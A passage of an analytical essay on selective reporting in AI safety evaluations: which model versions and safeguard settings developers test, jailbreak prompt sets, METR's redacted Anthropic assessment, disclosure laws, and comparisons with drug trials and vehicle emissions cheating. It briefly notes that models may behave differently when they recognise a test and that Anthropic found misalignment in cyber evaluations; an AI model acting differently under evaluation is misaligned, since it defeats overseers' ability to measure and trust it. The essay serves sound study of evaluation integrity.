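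The other report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), draws on AISI's tests of models before their release. The models tested included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Disabling safeguards normally makes a model look more dangerous than the product. The results are the right ones for judging what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards, but they overstate what ordinary customers could do. An outside tester can hardly run such a test without the developer's cooperation, so a developer that wanted only reassuring results could refuse access to the model without safeguards.

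### The same name on a newer checkpoint

In AISI's first test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed three of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. In May 2026, about a month after the model's launch, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint with the same name had completed six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

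Two equally capable checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about one time in four, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts, so it was probably better. A reader who knows only the name "Mythos Preview" can't tell which checkpoint's results apply to the version in use.

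With so few attempts, a developer could also make a model look safer through luck. Suppose it has four equally capable snapshots and gives each one ten attempts, with an even chance of success on each attempt. A snapshot succeeds five times on average, but the lowest of the four scores averages only 3.4. This is best-of-N selection, except that the developer would want the lowest score.

There is no evidence that Anthropic has reported an earlier snapshot's lower score in place of the release candidate's. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) that it generally tests several snapshots during training, then judges the risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A developer that follows this rule can't make that substitution, because the release candidate's results always count.

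### What Anthropic disclosed about its biological tests

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to everyone, while only vetted users have direct access to Mythos. Anthropic tested the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, and it promises to identify throughout which of the two it used. This matches the tests well to the released models, because a test of Mythos applies to the same underlying model that Fable's users have. By contrast, people could not download the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that ranked highly.

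Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also gave outside evaluators model versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both, as part of the framework it uses to comply with Californian and European rules.

The match was worse in the biological and chemical tests that relied on human experts. Participants generally used what Anthropic calls "an earlier (but representative) helpful-only snapshot", a version without the training and safeguards that make the model refuse. Using a helpful-only model made sense, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it keeps refusing. Even this version refused occasionally, though Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions much.

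Anthropic writes in the summary of its risk findings that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. If "section" means the whole chapter on risk evaluations, the detailed account a few pages later contradicts this.

It is also hard to check whether the earlier snapshot was representative. Two chemistry experts rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. When three people disagree this much about one version, their ratings can't reveal a modest difference between two versions. Anthropic would need to run the same tests on both snapshots, preferably ones scored automatically.

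The mismatch might have affected Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic based this partly on the model's lack of original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only experts notice. But it also writes that weaknesses like these may be "more pronounced" in the helpful-only version that the experts used. If so, removing the refusals made the model look less capable in this respect, which is the opposite of what the testers wanted.

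Anthropic reduced this problem by running its automated tests for the same threshold on the final version, where it also observed some of the weaknesses. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the human evidence for it comes from a model that differs from the released one in a relevant way.

### OpenAI's baselines and updates

OpenAI tests different configurations for different purposes. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports testing the model's responses to difficult requests without the product's safeguards. In the tests for users under 18, OpenAI kept the special protections on. Both choices are reasonable and OpenAI states them, but the first scores measure the model without those safeguards, while the second measure it with the protections for minors.

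OpenAI also had to choose which versions of its older models to compare with Astra. It warns that the older models' scores may come from updated versions, and so may differ from the scores it published at launch. If OpenAI has improved an older model since then, the comparison understates how much safer Astra is than that model was at launch. For a customer deciding whether to switch today, the updated model is the better comparison.

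The questions can also favour the new model. OpenAI's jailbreak tests use prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety training, and OpenAI developed these prompts by attacking its earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail independently on a tenth of all such prompts. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score zero and the new one 90 per cent, even though they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges this as a reason to expect lower scores from its older models. To check whether Astra's resistance extends to new attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in training.

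Some configuration errors are accidental. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had set up the tests wrongly.

A model can also change after release. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and on 27 October it published safety results for the change in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For the 24 days in between, the available system card described an older model. The outdated card probably did not make ChatGPT look safer than it was, since OpenAI reported that the update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent.

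### How much Google DeepMind reported

STREAM is a set of criteria for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three reports from that spring. For any one test, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most five of 19 applicable criteria, even counting those it met only partly. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another.

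These counts cover reporting in general, so they do not show that Google tested one version and released another. But the less a developer reports, the harder it is for a reader to rule that out. All three companies have since released newer models, and their reporting may have changed.

### Does the developer gain from a low score?

A developer may not want every measure of danger to be low. To show that it would gain from a low score, a reader has to work out what would have happened if the score had been higher.

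Some of the burdens of a high rating are known for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. Its own rules then required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, monitored all use of the model with tools, and paused non-compliant work until it complied. It also monitors outside customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing resources. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed the model's release earlier in the year because of its cyber capability.

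In November, OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol a High rating for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A lower rating would probably have saved OpenAI time and money, so these decisions are evidence against the simple story that developers choose versions and tests to hide danger.

They don't prove that OpenAI acted against its own interests. A low rating might not have been believable, because outsiders were also testing Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the tests by Irregular, a security company. The decision also came soon after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and testing. And a high rating can be good publicity. OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and a company looking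 for help with its computer security may take "Critical" as a recommendation.

The commercial benefit is clearer at Anthropic, which sells Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to look for flaws in customers' software. In the system card, Anthropic describes the cyber abilities of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest of any model it has released. High scores on cyber evaluations help sell the product, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to test the most capable version with the best settings. A careful safety tester would want to do the same, so readers can't infer Anthropic's motive from its choice of version.

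Anthropic has reasons to want both high and low scores in biology. Good results in the life sciences attract research customers, while a finding that the model could replace rare weapons experts would presumably bring stricter requirements. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of that threshold, but still restricted access to the model's more sensitive biological abilities, as it had for Mythos 5. The low rating therefore benefited Anthropic less than the threshold alone would suggest.

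The motive is simpler for refusals, since a developer looks more responsible if its model refuses more dangerous requests. Refusing harmless requests annoys customers, so OpenAI reports on those too. SecureBio's finding of 2.1 per cent was embarrassing for OpenAI, but SecureBio still published it after OpenAI had fixed the problem, and reports that it kept control of its own methods. If OpenAI had given an evaluator only the full product, the evaluator would have had nothing embarrassing to publish.

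### A pass mark works like a life annuity

One developer's model can pass a safety evaluation without making another's fail. If a developer tests a safer version than the one it deploys, the loss therefore falls on the customers, officials and members of the public who relied on the result. Similarly, the issuer of a life annuity lost money when nominees lived longer than it expected.

Suppose the standard allows a model to help with at most 1 per cent of dangerous requests. Without classifiers, the model helps with 20 per cent. The classifiers stop 98 per cent of those cases, so the full product helps with only 0.4 per cent of dangerous requests and passes. If the developer then offers the model without classifiers, or somebody finds a way round them, it will help with 20 per cent again.

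A few points can change a model's place in a close ranking, but they affect whether it reaches a pass mark only if its score is near that mark. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks for which Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Another snapshot could easily have scored 0.79 on the first. On the virology test that SecureBio also used, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, far above the experts' 0.22, so a slightly different snapshot would hardly have changed the conclusion. Anthropic later updated this test to support newer models' settings, and the scores of two older models changed: Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. This would have reversed their order on a leaderboard, but both models were still well above the experts.

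Whether Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 or 0.79 made little practical difference, because Anthropic already assumed that its strongest models could help people with basic training make known weapons, and applied the corresponding protections without waiting for proof. But these protections may also block harmless work by legitimate biologists, much as ordinary buyers would pay too much for annuities priced for the healthiest nominees.

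People who rely on a safety evaluation can lose out even when the developer has not chosen a favourable version of the model. After its models misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A model may also behave differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test, as OpenAI acknowledges in its account of Astra.

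AI evaluations differ from the annuities in who sets the terms and who bears the losses. The French Treasury set the price of its annuities, paid for its own mistakes and could see each year what they cost. OpenAI and Anthropic set many of their own thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them, but much of the possible harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision and might never learn that the tested version was different from the one in use. The developers also rely on the results themselves. OpenAI uses Astra for its own programming, so if it had tested an unusually harmless version and relaxed its controls, its own systems would have been among the first at risk. The Genevan bankers who named healthy young girls as nominees had no such reason to want the Treasury to price its annuities correctly.

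## Disclosure rules and selection by outsiders: drug trials, vehicle tests and AI

Medical researchers and car makers also test their own products and have often been free to choose which results to publish. Regulators in both fields have had decades to try remedies, while the first laws on AI evaluations are only a year or two old.

### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and cholesterol. If researchers decide afterwards which of these was the main outcome, they can pick one that improved. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of seeming to help on any one measure, it has a 22 per cent chance of seeming to help on at least one of ten unrelated measures. Registration limits this choice by making researchers name their main outcome publicly in advance. The US government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov,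 opened in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large drug and supplement trials funded by the American government's heart institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered beforehand, and 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only two (8 per cent) showed such a benefit. Researchers nearly always publish trials of this size, so unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the difference.

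Twelve of the registered trials found a significant improvement in some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main one, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 per cent) would have reported a benefit, almost the same share as before 2000.

The comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall, because other changes around 2000 could also have caused it. Kaplan and Irvin rule out tougher comparison treatments as the cause, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. They give more weight to the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less for a new treatment to add. The heart institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

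Their list of trials raises two more doubts about how much of the drop in benefits was due to registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so they probably registered after they had begun. Registering late would still have prevented researchers from changing the main outcome once the results were in, but not from changing it before they registered. The later trials also used different main outcomes. About half of the earlier trials used a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width, while 21 of the 25 later ones counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, which are harder to prevent. But even among trials that counted events, the share showing a benefit fell from seven in 14 to one in 21, so the difference in outcomes explains little of the drop. Registration probably explains some of it, though nobody can say how much.

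### Favourable results in fuel economy tests

American car makers run most official fuel economy tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of them. In 2012 its audits found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of many models by one to six miles per gallon. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*, the companies had allegedly run many tests and chosen favourable results instead of the average. The audits were part of the EPA's regular checks (Cooke, 2014, *Hyundai-Kia, the EPA, and 100 Million Reasons to Take Fuel Economy Seriously*), so the discovery did not depend on a whistleblower.

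Picking the best of several runs of the same car is best-of-N selection among identical copies. The company's entire gain is measurement error, which averaging the runs removes. But *Hyundai, Kia agree to $350M U.S. settlement over inflated mileage claims* (Automotive News, 2014) reports that the companies also tested at temperatures that gave the best fuel economy, so an average of those runs would still have been too high. Publishing every result would have helped only if the companies had also published the temperatures. Only a test under standard conditions could correct for both the choice of runs and the choice of temperatures.

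In the 2014 settlement, the companies agreed to pay a $100 million penalty, spend about $50 million on preventing a repeat, and give up emission credits worth more than $200 million. Together, these come to about $290 for each of the roughly 1.2 million cars involved, on top of what the companies were already paying owners for extra fuel. Meta's main punishment for the Llama 4 episode was bad publicity.

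A manufacturer can still specially prepare a car that it knows the EPA will test. The EPA therefore also tests the emissions of cars borrowed from private owners, which is like testing the AI model that customers use. For several years, though, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and reduced emissions only during the test. Choosing cars at random would not have exposed this, because they all had the same software. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the higher emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so outsiders need to choose the test conditions as well as the model.

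### What AI rules require

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, covers the most capable models.

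Under that chapter, the developer chooses most of the tests but must use up-to-date methods. It must give its evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so it cannot offer them only a model that refuses everything. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, describes two exceptions, which apply if the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator or if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar safety is judged partly by benchmark scores, so a developer that could choose flattering benchmarks might avoid outside testing.

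The law firm BCLP notes that before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends its safety report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The public receives at most a summary. The full report must include at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This prevents the developer from showing only its favourite examples, but if one answer in ten is bad, five random answers will include no bad ones 59 per cent of the time.

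California relies more on public disclosure. Its *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model (one trained with very large amounts of computing power). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can therefore comply without any outside evaluation. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as the transparency report, and that developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

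According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement. The auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety rules, so they could not have objected to a favourable choice of model that those rules allowed.

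| | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model version | Developer, but evaluators need access to the one with the fewest safeguards | Developer |
| Who chooses the tests | Developer, and outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Developer |
| Who receives the results | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public, in summary and with redactions |
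| Must the developer report how many variants it tested? | No | No |

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, but they still choose their own tests. Developers who follow a reporting standard such as STREAM disclose much more detail about each test, but these standards are voluntary.

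### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A developer can also give outsiders far more access than the law requires. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. METR's staff worked the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Although the study covered a company's research rather than a single model, someone still had to choose what to measure and what to publish.

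METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An evaluator who wanted an alarming or reassuring headline could have reported only the highest or lowest figure. METR published the range, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the method.

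METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot see it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said its aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on them.

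Anthropic's reason is plausible, because rivals could copy methods that worked and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down. It is harder to tell whether the conclusion itself was unwelcome. Faster progress alarms people who want stricter regulation, but it may appeal to investors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

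METR's other finding was embarrassing for Anthropic, which had published a risk report in August and given METR a fuller private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was as consistent with 1.3 as with 1.97.

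METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public report had understated the acceleration. Someone who had read only the public report could not have discovered the understatement.

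METR did not fully control what it examined. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed this, which is better than leaving it out, but readers still don't know how the computing power was divided.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and its own staff disagreed about parts of it. This supports an argument that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made in a personal capacity in September. Accountants can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because they broadly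 agree on how to read them, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. Other experts therefore need to see the evidence as well as the evaluator's verdict.

### How much of the gain each remedy removes

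In the earlier example, the best of ten variants scored 34.4 points above the average, and 6.9 of those points were luck. The table shows by how many points the published score would still be too high, on average, if regulators adopted only one remedy.

| Remedy | Developer releases the winner | Developer releases an average variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 34.4 |
| Publish the number of variants, so that readers can subtract the luck | 0 | 27.5 |
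| Test the winner again on new questions | 0 | 27.5 |
| Require the released model to be the tested one | 6.9 | Not allowed |
| Test the released model on new questions | 0 | 0 |

Publishing the number of variants takes almost no effort, but readers also need to know how widely the scores vary to make the correction, so it is better to publish every score. A developer could evade the rule by counting only finished models and not the checkpoints, settings or prompts it tried. It could also choose a variant using a private benchmark and then truthfully report a single attempt on the public one. Luck on the private questions mostly does not carry over to the public ones, so users would get a well-chosen model with a fair score, but readers would still overestimate the developer's typical variant.

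Registration deals with more kinds of choice. A developer would name the model version, benchmarks, prompts and number of attempts before the test, and could not replace any of them afterwards. But a benchmark may take only an afternoon, so a developer could run twenty in secret and then register a plan to use the five with the best results. Nobody can easily do this with a heart trial, which takes years and needs hundreds of patients. To prevent developers from testing before they register, someone else would have to withhold the questions until the developer had filed its plan.

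A rigid plan could also be dangerous in a safety evaluation, because testers need to investigate when a model does something unexpected. They could report these unplanned tests separately, as the heart researchers did with the outcomes they had not named as the main ones.

Singh and colleagues proposed that Chatbot Arena stop developers from withdrawing scores. Readers would then see the variants that lost. The winner's score would still partly reflect luck, but readers could estimate how much. A developer might respond by testing its variants elsewhere first, or by not taking part.

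Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR let each company withdraw without publicity at any point before the company approved the release of its private information. Readers can see that four companies completed the process, but not whether a fifth began and withdrew. Without this option, some of the four might have refused to join. METR could still let companies withdraw but name any that did, though a cautious company might object to that too.

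Testing the winner again adds only one run to the ten the developer has already made. The new questions may be expensive, particularly if experts must write and check them. A developer that runs the second test itself can repeat it until it likes the result, so an outsider should run it and publish the first valid score. Even then, the developer may have trained the model on questions in the same style, in which case the new questions would not show how well it does on other work.

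To prove that the tested model is the one in use, a developer could record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. An inspector inside the company could compare fingerprints taken before and after release. The fingerprints would also have to cover the classifiers, settings and standing instructions, since one checkpoint of GPT-6.2 Astra refused either none or all of SecureBio's dangerous requests depending on its configuration. People who only use the product cannot calculate the fingerprint, so they would have to trust the inspector.

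Frequent updates make this expensive, because each one changes the fingerprint. Requiring a new evaluation every time would discourage developers from fixing small faults. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring a new report only after a substantial modification. But a developer could make many small changes that add up to a large one, none of which requires a report.

Drawing prompts by lot from real conversations would remove the developer's choice of wording, topics and users. Someone would still have to decide which conversations are eligible, just as Parliament decided who could go on the lists for the 1789 lot. A simple draw also misses rare questions. If one US conversation in 10,000 asks Claude whom or what to vote for, testers would need about a million conversations to find a hundred examples. They can divide the conversations into categories and draw from each, but then the choice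 of categories affects the result. Users may also object to strangers reading their conversations.

When a company has several model versions in use, one can also be chosen for testing at random, which would resemble the EPA's tests of customers' cars. But random selection is a poor way to look for dangerous abilities. If one version in ten could help somebody make a weapon, a single random draw would miss it nine times out of ten. A fixed rule, such as the EU code's provision giving testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards, works better because testers examine the most dangerous version and the developer still has little choice.

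### Would disclosure expose trade secrets?

The strength of this objection depends on what the developer has to disclose. Rivals learn little about how a model works from the number of variants tested or from a fingerprint. They learn more from the scores of unreleased variants, perhaps including which abilities the company is working on. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted could help them directly. So commercial secrecy is a serious reason against publishing all of METR's evidence but a weak one against disclosing how many variants a developer tried. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could help malicious actors, a separate concern that is strong for biological tests.

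A regulator could see the secrets without making them public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the AI Act's disclosures to regulators. The European approach lets officials examine details that a company would never publish, but the public has to trust officials who may lack the time and expertise to challenge the company. California's SB 53 has a weaker safeguard. A developer that redacts a report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits. It must also keep the original for five years, so investigators could later check whether the secret was genuine.

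Without such a check, a developer can call an embarrassing result confidential. METR's right to disclose important redactions reduces this danger, but METR decides which ones count as important. In the Frontier Risk Report, it mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement.

### Evaluators who need the developer's goodwill

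In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR shares a building with employees of some of those companies. METR has about 35 employees, far fewer than Anthropic. It refuses payment but accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Above all, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

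METR itself had disclosed the social ties and the shared building. The funding argument is weaker, since Gyges admits having no proof that the donors meant the money to reach METR. Less than two months after the essay, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast its research was accelerating, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would be very unlikely to do. METR also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

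But METR acknowledges in the Frontier Risk Report that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not think particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each decision may have been reasonable, but a government inspector with a legal right of entry would have had less need to make them.

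Anthropic's own criteria would exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic could still choose among those that qualify. It has invited METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and there is no evidence that it chose them for leniency. But a developer that learns which evaluators are lenient and invites them back gains in the same way as one that picks its best variant. If four equally honest evaluators differed only by chance in how they judged a model, the most favourable verdict would on average be about one standard deviation better than a typical one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators at random from a list of qualified organisations, and developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying their evaluators directly.

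Outsiders may also gain from finding danger. A nonprofit whose donors worry about AI could attract more money with an alarming report, and a security company may win customers. Letting outsiders choose the tests does not remove these interests, so evaluators need to register their plans and publish their failed tests as well. The heart trials offer some encouragement, because drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 registered trials, yet at most two of those 23 found a benefit on the main outcome.
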